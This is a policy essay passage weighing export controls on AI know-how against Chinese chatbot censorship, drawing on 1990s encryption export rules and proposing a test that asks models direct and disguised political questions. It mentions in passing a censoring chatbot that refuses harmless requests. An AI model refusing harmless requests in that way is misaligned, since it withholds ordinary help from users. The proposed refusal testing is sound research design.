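A supporter of controls could stop trying to restrict papers and focus on knowledge that researchers don't write down. A published paper is available to everyone at once, whereas advice on why a training run failed passes from one person to another, and a company can often prevent that with an employment contract. Such a control is also easier to defend in court, because courts have long accepted limits on private transfers of technical skill.

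The poor encryption products that the National Research Council examined give this argument some support. Their makers had a good public cipher but still built programs that an attacker could break, because they did not know how to handle keys or were careless. The committee thought that many users bought from established companies because published knowledge is hard to turn into a secure product. A censor with only a paper might likewise build a chatbot that refuses harmless requests, such as a question about a recipe that mentions a sensitive date.

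However, experience spreads across borders. In 1996 RSA Data Security, an American company, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese scientists to develop new encryption software. The committee listed working with foreign counterparts as one of the apparently legal ways to get around the export rules. By 1999 Hoffman's team thought that foreign and American products were similar in quality.

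Chinese companies also have less to learn from Americans about censoring models than foreign programmers once had to learn about encryption. They have had to tune their models for the regulator since 2023, and they probably know more than any American laboratory about making a model avoid Chinese political subjects without becoming useless. American know-how would help them more with general problems, such as keeping a model's behaviour stable over a long task. Controlling that know-how might somewhat slow a Chinese developer's work on the whole product, but censorship would be a small part of the effect.

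### How anyone could tell whether a delay mattered

A government that proposed a control could test part of its case beforehand. American companies sometimes use a method privately for months before they publish it. Researchers could take several such methods and test successive Chinese models released before and after each one was published. They would ask each model the same political questions, both directly and in disguise, along with harmless questions on nearby subjects. Where a company has released a model's weights, researchers could run it on their own computers, without any filter the company puts around it.

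If Chinese models became much better at refusing political requests soon after a method was published, and had not been improving at that rate before, the paper probably helped. If they improved just as fast while the method was secret, their developers had either found it themselves or managed without it. The researchers should also test whether the models became better at refusing dangerous requests, because a paper that improved both kinds of refusal would have a benefit to weigh against the harm.

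They would then have to decide how much a delay was worth. The physicists who withheld their results on graphite in 1940 gained a great deal from a few years' delay, because the war ended before Germany could build a working reactor. Censorship has no comparable end date. If a control held back a better method for a year, people in China would get some answers that a more tightly censored chatbot would have withheld, but some models would also be less safe during that year.
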